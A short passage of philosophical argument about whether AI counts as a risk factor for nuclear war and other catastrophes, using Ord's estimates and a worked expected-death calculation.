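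Another objection is that almost any technology would count as a risk factor. The telephone let a hoax caller alarm Pakistan's government in 2008, and television can spread false beliefs about the climate. The best reply is to count a technology only if it raises the risk on balance and by a meaningful amount. The telephone might then not count, because governments also use it to end crises, and AI might not count either. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who calls AI a risk factor after describing only its possible harms.

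Critics can also point out that neither nuclear war nor climate change is likely to end humanity's long-term potential, and Ord's own estimates support this. But a danger can deserve urgent attention without being existential. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm.

Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills at least 100 million people. If AI raised that chance by a fifth, to 12%, it would add at least 2 million expected deaths. The same proportional rise in Ord's 0.1% estimate of existential risk from nuclear war would add only 0.02 percentage points. Even a government that ignored humanity's long-term future would have good reason to prevent those deaths.
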